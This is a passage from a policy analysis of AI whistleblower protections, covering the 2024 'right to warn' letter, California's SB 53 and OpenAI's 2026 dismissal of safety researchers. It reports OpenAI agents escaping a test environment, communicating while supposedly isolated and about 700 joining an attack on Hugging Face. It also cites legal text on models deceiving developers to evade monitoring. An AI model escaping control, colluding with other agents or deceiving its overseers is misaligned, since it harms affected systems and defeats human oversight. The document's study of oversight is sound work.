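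Nanda, the only current employee of any company to sign by name, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer. He wanted to make clear that the demands applied to every company. His statement made the letter more credible as a proposal, but it also shows that people could sign without having any wrongdoing to report.

The letter described no particular incident at any company. When the hosts of a New York Times podcast pressed Kokotajlo for examples that month, he said that confidentiality made it "tricky" to give them, according to Gazetteer SF. He added that people could see the danger from public information. If he is right, an outside expert could make the same case about the danger, and insiders mainly add credibility. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, told the same outlet that everyone involved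 worried about being sued.

Some signatories later made more specific claims. Saunders (2024) told a Senate hearing that September that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Investigators could check that claim against security logs and repair records if they could obtain them. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright also joined a brief that former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

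### Three cases

The letter did not define its main terms. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. It defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how systems work that would help another organisation copy them. It defines confidential information much more broadly, as anything about the company that isn't public, such as internal discussions.

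Suppose an employee sees her company release a model without running a safety test that it had promised to run. The omission is confidential, but it isn't a trade secret, because no competitor could use it to copy the model. Under the second principle she could report it anonymously, and under the third she could tell the public. It is less clear whether she would have to use the anonymous process first, because the third principle sets no order but the conditions on the fourth suggest one. Managers might also guess who she was if only five people knew about the omission. To check her report, a board could look up the test records, but an independent organisation would have to ask the company for them. Nothing in the letter would make the company hand them over, whereas a judge could order it to in discovery.

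Suppose an engineer thinks a launch should wait, and his managers hear him out in a meeting but disagree. The first principle would protect him if he criticised the launch using public facts. The third would apparently also let him describe the meeting, because internal discussions are not trade secrets under Saunders's definitions. Almost any objection to a launch is an argument that the system could cause harm, and the principles don't require the harm to be serious or the belief reasonable. This is the hardest case for a company to accept. Managers who expect to read about their meetings in a newspaper may hold fewer meetings or stop taking notes, which would leave less evidence for anyone who investigates later.

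A third employee has found that a model will help people build a weapon if they phrase their requests a certain way, but she can prove it only by revealing details of how the model works. The third principle does not protect her because it excludes trade secrets. The second would let her show the details in confidence to the board, a regulator and outside experts. If they did nothing, the fourth would let her publish. In Saunders's example, an employee who gets no answer from the company within 30 days talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. But in this case the details that prove the danger would also help someone cause it. If the company had no adequate process, the fourth principle would let her publish them immediately, as long as she disclosed no more than necessary.

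Courts deal with this problem through protective orders, and the independent organisation in the second principle could do something similar. Saunders wanted it to have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. The public would have to trust the organisation's judgement, but that is safer than publishing the method.

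### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making a serious mistake, in an exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist. But he wrote that leaks of confidential information from AI companies could be "outright dangerous", and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged right. He thought protecting discussions of risk that reveal nothing confidential would have been enough.

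"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, given the conditions on the fourth principle, but Achiam has a point because in practice the employee would decide whether those conditions held. His narrower protection would help an engineer who objects to a launch using only public facts, but not an employee who saw the company skip a test, since the skipped test is confidential.

In reply to critics, Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's detailed, published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. The public could not tell whether the company was following the plan, and commercial pressure might leave the testing teams too little time. An employee who noticed this would have "no one to turn to but the company itself", and could be fired and sued for damages if she went public.

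Achiam also worried about trust inside companies. He argued that staff had long been free to talk publicly about the dangers of advanced AI on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers announced that they might "scuttle" a launch or attack it afterwards, he thought, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Insiders can replace discovery only if they know what their company is doing, so a right to disclose could undermine itself if it led companies to share less with the people most likely to use it.

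Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, replied from her own experience that colleagues sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her account is good evidence that a company can tolerate internal objections, but little evidence of how those colleagues would behave if they thought she might take the discussion to a journalist.

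Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, backed the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He argued that people should break the rules in a real emergency and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue them. Expecting people to accept the consequences would discourage trivial leaks, but it would also leave the public dependent on the few who, like Kokotajlo, are willing to risk most of what they own.

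The companies said little. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to a new safety committee and an anonymous Integrity Line, open at all hours since that April. Google declined to comment. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* reported that Anthropic had not immediately responded, though Askell mentioned that it had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy.

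A hotline can meet part of the second principle by protecting the caller's identity, but if complaints stay inside the company, managers judge complaints about their own decisions. Saunders's example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and has a reason to suppress anything embarrassing. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders still found it very hard to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments.

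### Warnings when nobody has broken the law

The signatories were largely right about the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no general whistleblower statute. Federal protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of lawbreaking. The paper describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could escape its test environment and told the government before the model reached Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

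Federal employees have had a broader right for decades to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give people who work on AI a similar right and extend it to dangers to national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August.

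AI risks may not fit the "substantial and specific danger" test well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive, which could make such a danger hard to prove. The skipped safety test, for example, shows that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, which is alarming but doesn't prove that it is. The Senate bill would ease the problem by requiring only a reasonable belief.

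*Safety Features* also describes a looser proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover the skipped test and probably many disagreements about launches. Legislators who want to protect warnings about uncertain dangers have to accept some that prove mistaken. How many mistaken warnings they should accept depends largely on who receives them, because a mistaken report to a regulator wastes some time, while a mistaken public disclosure can permanently expose secrets.

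### Which principles took hold

Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University, told TechRepublic at the time that she thought companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them. Her prediction has been more accurate for the later principles than for the first.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both started to drop their non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, so it had little to do with those changes. The letter's first principle goes further than either company's change, because it covers any economic benefit an employee has earned, including the chance to sell shares. In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI to remove any other terms it could use to penalise critics, such as its power to exclude people from share sales. OpenAI repeated in its reply that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

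AIWI reports scores from the January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which rates companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to blow the whistle on safety problems. Anthropic scored ten out of ten, and OpenAI and Google each scored seven. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full policy. However, AIWI doubts that the protections are legally binding and finds it unclear how independent the process is from executives and lawyers. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither the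 policy nor the law creates the independent expert body that the letter's second principle calls for.

The third principle is harder to assess because it concerns a company's culture. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI has moved away from it, citing the dismissal of three safety researchers whom the company accused of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute the accusation, and Turner, Scorah and Koch are campaigners with a settled view of OpenAI. AIWI's account of what followed the letter names no company that accepted the fourth principle.

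The letter's clearest influence was on legislation. Bommasani and colleagues cited it in their report to California's governor, which helped shape SB 53. SB 53 protects certain reports of catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken the law. But an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already had whistleblower provisions, so legislators might have acted without the letter.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

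Two years later, a much larger group of insiders signed a very different statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing development across all the leading companies.

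As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to exist, because no company or country could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nanda and Ziegler signed, as they had in 2024, and so did Achiam.

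The 2024 signatories wanted companies to give up some control over what their staff could say. The signatories of the 2026 statement asked companies for nothing and needed no confidential information to make their case. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A statement that a company helped write is unlikely to contain anything the company wants to hide, though this doesn't make the signatories insincere.

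The statement does have some value as evidence. Lawyers had to extract the tobacco industry's private beliefs from its files, but here senior executives signed a dated public warning, so they would struggle to claim after a disaster that they had not foreseen the danger. However, the statement doesn't describe anyone's conduct. It doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face or show whether any company had skipped a test or ignored a warning.

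Many people did not want to be identified, even with their employers' approval. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had endorsed the statement, so fear of the employer is probably not the only reason insiders withhold their names.

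## What California's SB 53 protects

Since 1 January 2026, California law has protected some employees of AI developers who report a danger of catastrophe, even when nobody has broken a law. The protection is part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It grants part of what the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted, but only to staff whose work concerns the gravest risks, and only when they report to certain people. Other employees must rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that protects reports of lawbreaking.

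### Which companies and dangers count

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training that modifies the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the whistleblower rules bind every frontier developer, but only large ones must run an anonymous internal channel.

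Outsiders can't always tell which companies have crossed the computing threshold. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Yet Anthropic, which supported the bill, had described itself as a developer the bill would govern. An employee deciding whether to speak has to know if her employer qualifies, though she can find out more easily than an outsider.

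A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
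- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so an employee could not count investors' losses from a scandal toward the billion-dollar threshold.

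Some very large harms fall outside this definition. LawAI points out that a cyberattack does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however much damage it does. A model's contribution to hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways would not count either if no single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

### Who is a covered employee

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, the Labor Code recognises four kinds of incident:

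1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

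The list of incidents determines only whose job qualifies for protection. An evaluator whose job is to prevent a loss of control is a covered employee even if no model ever escapes. Section 1107.1 separately sets out what covered employees may report, including dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The law has been misunderstood because most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened. A comparison table in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025, San Francisco Public Press) wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

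It is much less clear how many people qualify. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights are arguably a loss of property in themselves, while a narrow reading includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide. The Act requires judges to interpret it liberally, which favours the broad reading, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled.

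### What she may report, and to whom

A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and may not retaliate against her for making one. It also may not sign a contract that stops her from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing at least once a year.

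These rules would have limited, but not voided, the agreements that OpenAI used until 2024. The company could not have used a confidentiality agreement to block a report to the Attorney General. Threatening to cancel someone's equity over such a report would probably have counted as retaliation, though the Act does not mention equity in this context. SB 53 would not have stopped the company from enforcing a promise never to criticise it in public.

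A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether the Act means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This hardly matters, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority. A more serious problem, which LawAI also raises, is that the Act does not define "federal authority", so a letter to a member of Congress may not qualify.

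She can also call a whistleblower hotline that the state Attorney General already ran before SB 53. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring confidentiality when employees report to outside authorities, but the older law on the hotline partly fills this gap. That law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

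The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

Reasonable cause requires more than a sincere worry, but an employee can have it and still turn out to be wrong. Section 1102.5 uses the same phrase, and Shouse Law, a California law firm, explains that an employee who reasonably but mistakenly reported a violation keeps her protection. A whistleblower needs grounds for her belief, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the difficulty when she told Winshell that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to demonstrate how much damage a risk would cause. The thresholds also apply to the size of the possible harm rather than its likelihood,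 so a small chance of a pandemic could be a catastrophic risk if it is foreseeable and material.

But the Act does not explain how likely a harm must be to count as material, or what makes a danger specific. A judge would probably want an identifiable way for the harm to happen, so a test in which a model explained how to make a particular pathogen would qualify more easily than a belief that the company was moving too fast. In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called these terms "inherently subjective" in a field where researchers disagree about what is risky. The groups wanted a clear line between protected and unprotected reports. Employees need one too, because an employee who guesses wrong may lose her job.

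### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint about his own decisions.

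LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished her. Identifying her may not be hard when few people knew the facts, and the Act does not explicitly forbid the company to try. The Act also does not specify who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

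### If the company retaliates

Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General. If she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is higher than hers, which makes sense because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

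A covered employee can also ask for a court order to protect her while the case continues, such as one restoring her job. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules, and must consider whether its conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published before the final vote, calls this a "layoff shield", arguing that an employee who expects to lose her job could file a weak claim and delay the decision for months. The concern is fair, since even a bad claim takes time and money to defeat. But she would need some evidence that the company had retaliated against her for a report, and the company could still dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

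The Act lets a judge award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but section 1107.1 does not mention back pay or damages. Luskin expects this omission to cause further litigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, assumes that employees can claim damages. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other state laws. These include damages for violations of section 1102.5, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

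Greenberg Traurig also lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million among the consequences of non-compliance, but the Act applies that penalty to large developers that break its transparency rules, not to retaliation against whistleblowers. LawAI gives the penalty for retaliation as $10,000, which comes from section 1102.5. As worded, that penalty covers only violations of section 1102.5 itself, so it may not apply when an employee reports a danger that involves no lawbreaking. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so a lawsuit for lost pay and equity would deter it more.

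### Employees outside the safety teams

Section 1102.5 applies to employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for telling a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about what she reasonably believes is a violation of a law or regulation. It also may not punish her because it suspects she is about to report. If she sues, the burden of proof shifts to the employer as it does under SB 53.

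SB 53 made this older law more useful by imposing new rules on AI developers. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may not make materially misleading statements about any of this. A large developer that breaches its own framework now violates SB 53, which closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out. Any of its employees may report the breach.

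In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group could see that no assessment had been published, but an OpenAI engineer or salesperson who knew whether one existed could have told the Attorney General under section 1102.5, even if they were not responsible for safety.

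That engineer would have to be careful about trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so it gives a covered employee firmer protection when she has to reveal how a model works. Other employees have to rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act.

The table shows whom the two California laws protect, assuming the person has reasonable cause and, except in the last column, reports to a recipient the law recognises.

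| Who reports | A catastrophic danger, with no law broken | A violation of law | Either one, to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other employee | No | Yes | No |
| Worker employed by a staffing agency | No | Probably | No |
| Independent contractor or outside evaluator | No | No | No |

### Five cases

A risk evaluator finds that her company's new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon and that its safeguards don't stop it. Managers decide to release the model anyway. She writes to the Attorney General describing the test results. SB 53 protects her because assessing this kind of risk is her job, the Attorney General is a permitted recipient, and the tests give her reasonable cause. It is less certain whether she may also copy and send the full test records. The Act protects "disclosing" information but does not explain what an employee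 may take from the company's systems to do so.

A product engineer at the same company sees the same results and writes the same letter. SB 53 does not protect his warning about the danger, because he works on the app's payment system and is not responsible for the risk. If the company broke its own framework by releasing the model, or publicly denied what the tests had found, he may report that under section 1102.5. But if it followed a weak framework and described the results honestly, it may have broken no law, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects him. Luskin points out that California judges also let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, which might help him. If the company did break a rule, he would be safer reporting that than the weapon, although the Attorney General most needs to know about the weapon.

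If a contractor had run the tests, her protection would depend on who employed her. Neither law protects a self-employed tester, though LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is an employee. If she worked for a staffing agency, the AI company probably could not punish her for reporting a violation, because section 1102.5 treats certain businesses that use an agency's workers as employers. Neither law protects an outside organisation that the company hired to evaluate the model. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, warn that a non-disclosure agreement could stop such an organisation from reporting concerns to a regulator, or even to the company's own board.

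A safety researcher who takes the evaluator's results to a journalist has no protection under either law, however serious or imminent the danger. If she wrote to the Attorney General first, she would be protected for doing that but not for talking to the journalist afterwards. If the company then dismissed her, it would have a good chance of proving that it would have dismissed anyone who leaked confidential results. SB 53 has no equivalent to the fourth principle of the "right to warn" letter, which would have protected her if other processes had failed.

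Finally, suppose a security specialist who is a covered employee discovers that an AI agent could break into hospital billing systems without human direction. She expects about $50 million in damage and no injuries. The danger is specific and substantial, but the expected damage is far below $1 billion, so SB 53 does not protect a report about the danger alone. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had also broken a law. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law can cover a significant danger to even one person.

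The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply the threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack did not trigger California's disclosure rules. But an incident can cause much less damage than it might have. If a covered employee had seen agents escaping from their test environment beforehand, she could have argued that an attack on a more critical target might cost billions. That argument is reasonable, but she would have risked losing her job if a judge rejected it. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, but its request concerned monitoring and security, not whistleblowers.

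### How the bill became narrower

In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, tried to regulate the most powerful models with an earlier bill, *SB 1047*. It would have let employees report an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which became the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

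Early drafts of SB 53 protected more people than the version that passed. They covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to Winshell. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as covering both employees and contractors. After amendments between 2 and 5 September, the bill no longer covered contractors, and it protected reports of catastrophic danger only if they came from employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents.

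At least one change to the bill made protection easier to get. As introduced, the bill required a risk of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*. The final Act lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The bill became narrower "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis, which does not identify who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener could not recall the details. The Senate Rules Committee released letters about the bill but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, so the public record does not show who wanted contractors removed.

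### Arguments over the narrow scope

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, gave Winshell the fullest public defence of the changes. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets or being "dragged in public".

This is a good reason not to protect every disclosure to the press, but a weaker reason to exclude a contractor who writes confidentially to the Attorney General. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. If those safeguards are adequate for a safety researcher's report, they should be adequate for a contractor's report about the same model. The number of reports could still be a problem if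 the Attorney General's staff had to read hundreds from people who had misunderstood a test.

LawAI sees one advantage in limiting who can report, because the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are often the best placed to judge them. But this doesn't justify excluding outside evaluators, who may know as much about a model's dangers as anyone inside the company. Ganz and Koch argue that these evaluators are among the best placed to oversee models because they don't share the developer's conflicts of interest.

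The threshold for catastrophic risk is easier to defend. The experts who advised Newsom had recommended focusing on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies, and the committee cites this advice to explain the definition. The employers' groups argued that existing law already covered whistleblowing about AI and that a special standard for one industry would cause confusion, but they ignored dangers that break no law.

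Wiener called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports about safety practices that break no law. Winshell replies that federal laws on aviation, railways and motor vehicles already protect such reports, and that they cover contractors too. Those examples show that an industry can operate with broader protection. However, an airline mechanic can often compare a faulty part with an established standard, while AI researchers still disagree about what a safe test result looks like. Broad protection in AI would therefore produce more mistaken reports, though confidential ones to a regulator would do little harm.

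### What happens to a report

SB 53 permits an employee to report, but its whistleblower sections lack two of the five things that discovery supplies: compulsory disclosure and a broad search of the company's files. The Attorney General could use a report to decide what to demand under his own investigative powers. LawAI cautions that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has created a danger without breaking a law, which is where SB 53 adds most to the older protections.

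The law does more to create records at the time of events. When someone uses a large developer's anonymous channel, the company must tell its directors about the report and its response within the quarter. *More on SB 53* calls the result a "discovery goldmine" because people who later sued could use the documents to argue that the board knew of a problem and failed to act. The post predicts that companies will respond with defensive paperwork rather than better safety, and recommends that the law preserve legal privilege over the reports. But after a disaster, a dated briefing would help show what directors had known. Companies could still route these reports through lawyers and claim privilege, and a judge might have to decide which ones to release.

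A protected report does not have to be sworn, and nobody cross-examines the person who makes it. But if the company dismisses her in retaliation, she has suffered an injury of her own and can sue. Her lawyers could then demand documents and question managers under oath about why they dismissed her. They might also obtain the safety tests behind her report, since those would help show that she had reasonable cause. SB 53 could therefore give someone standing before any catastrophe happens, but only after the company has retaliated against an employee. The company may also be able to keep the dispute out of open court, since SB 53, as Luskin notes, permits agreements to settle such claims in private arbitration. Even in court, the documents might stay under a protective order.

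The public would not normally see the report. The Attorney General may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but nobody can obtain it through a public records request. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports he has reviewed. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the reports may contain information that could endanger public safety. That is plausible for a report on how to make a model help with a weapon, but much less plausible for a report about a test that a company skipped.

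As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have published any figures on covered employees' reports, and no lawsuit under sections 1107 to 1107.2 appears to have become public. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but not under those sections. Employees may still have made reports, since a successful confidential report might never become public.

Some evidence suggests that insiders doubt the value of reporting to officials. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert. The office's first yearly summary may show how many covered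 employees have reported to it, but not which companies they worked for or whether they were right.

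## Dismissals in 2026 and the gaps in legal protection

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside organisations that evaluate AI models. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, and denies that it fired them for raising concerns. California's whistleblower laws protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator.

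### METR's investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. METR had no power to compel evidence, so it relied on OpenAI for records and on OpenAI's staff to explain them. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

In late August, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If someone had sued on the day of the attack, the two sides would probably still have been arguing then over whether the case could go ahead. The investigation was fast because OpenAI agreed to it, but OpenAI could have refused.

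On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four voluntary commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Turner, Scorah and Koch point out that the dismissals came two days after the signing, and they accuse OpenAI of punishing people for the openness it had just promised. All three help AI whistleblowers, and their article is advocacy. Another possible explanation for the timing is that a company about to give outsiders more access has good reason to enforce its rules on who may tell them what.

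### What each side says

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

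Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

Korbak studied whether people can monitor AI models by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on social media. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation.

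Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. By his account, which Turner, Scorah and Koch quote, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

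Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to evaluators. She had access to an executive's email so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes.

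OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

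### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

The three acknowledge much of the underlying conduct. Korbak communicated closely with METR, Balesni shared materials with people outside the company, and Wang opened an email she was not supposed to read. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted any of this.

OpenAI and the letter disagree about whether Korbak's conduct was allowed. OpenAI says its policies were "clear", while the letter describes policies that were still changing. If the letter is right, it is harder to blame Korbak for breaking a rule that had not been set. But unsettled rules also give an employee more reason to ask before sharing something sensitive, and the letter does not mention any written permission. Dated copies of the policies and Korbak's messages to METR and his managers would probably resolve most of the disagreement.

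The motive is also in dispute. The letter does not accuse OpenAI of retaliating for a particular warning, but Balesni wrote on social media that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He and Korbak are better witnesses to what managers told them than to why the managers acted. Their accounts and OpenAI's could all be accurate, because a company could sincerely regard saying too much to an evaluator as mishandling information.

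Outsiders don't know which documents or conversations OpenAI objected to, what else its investigation found, or whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. The three also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised this rumour with them. They deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model, and argue that the article harmed their efforts to limit designs that make models harder to monitor. This gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked, but doesn't prove that they didn't.

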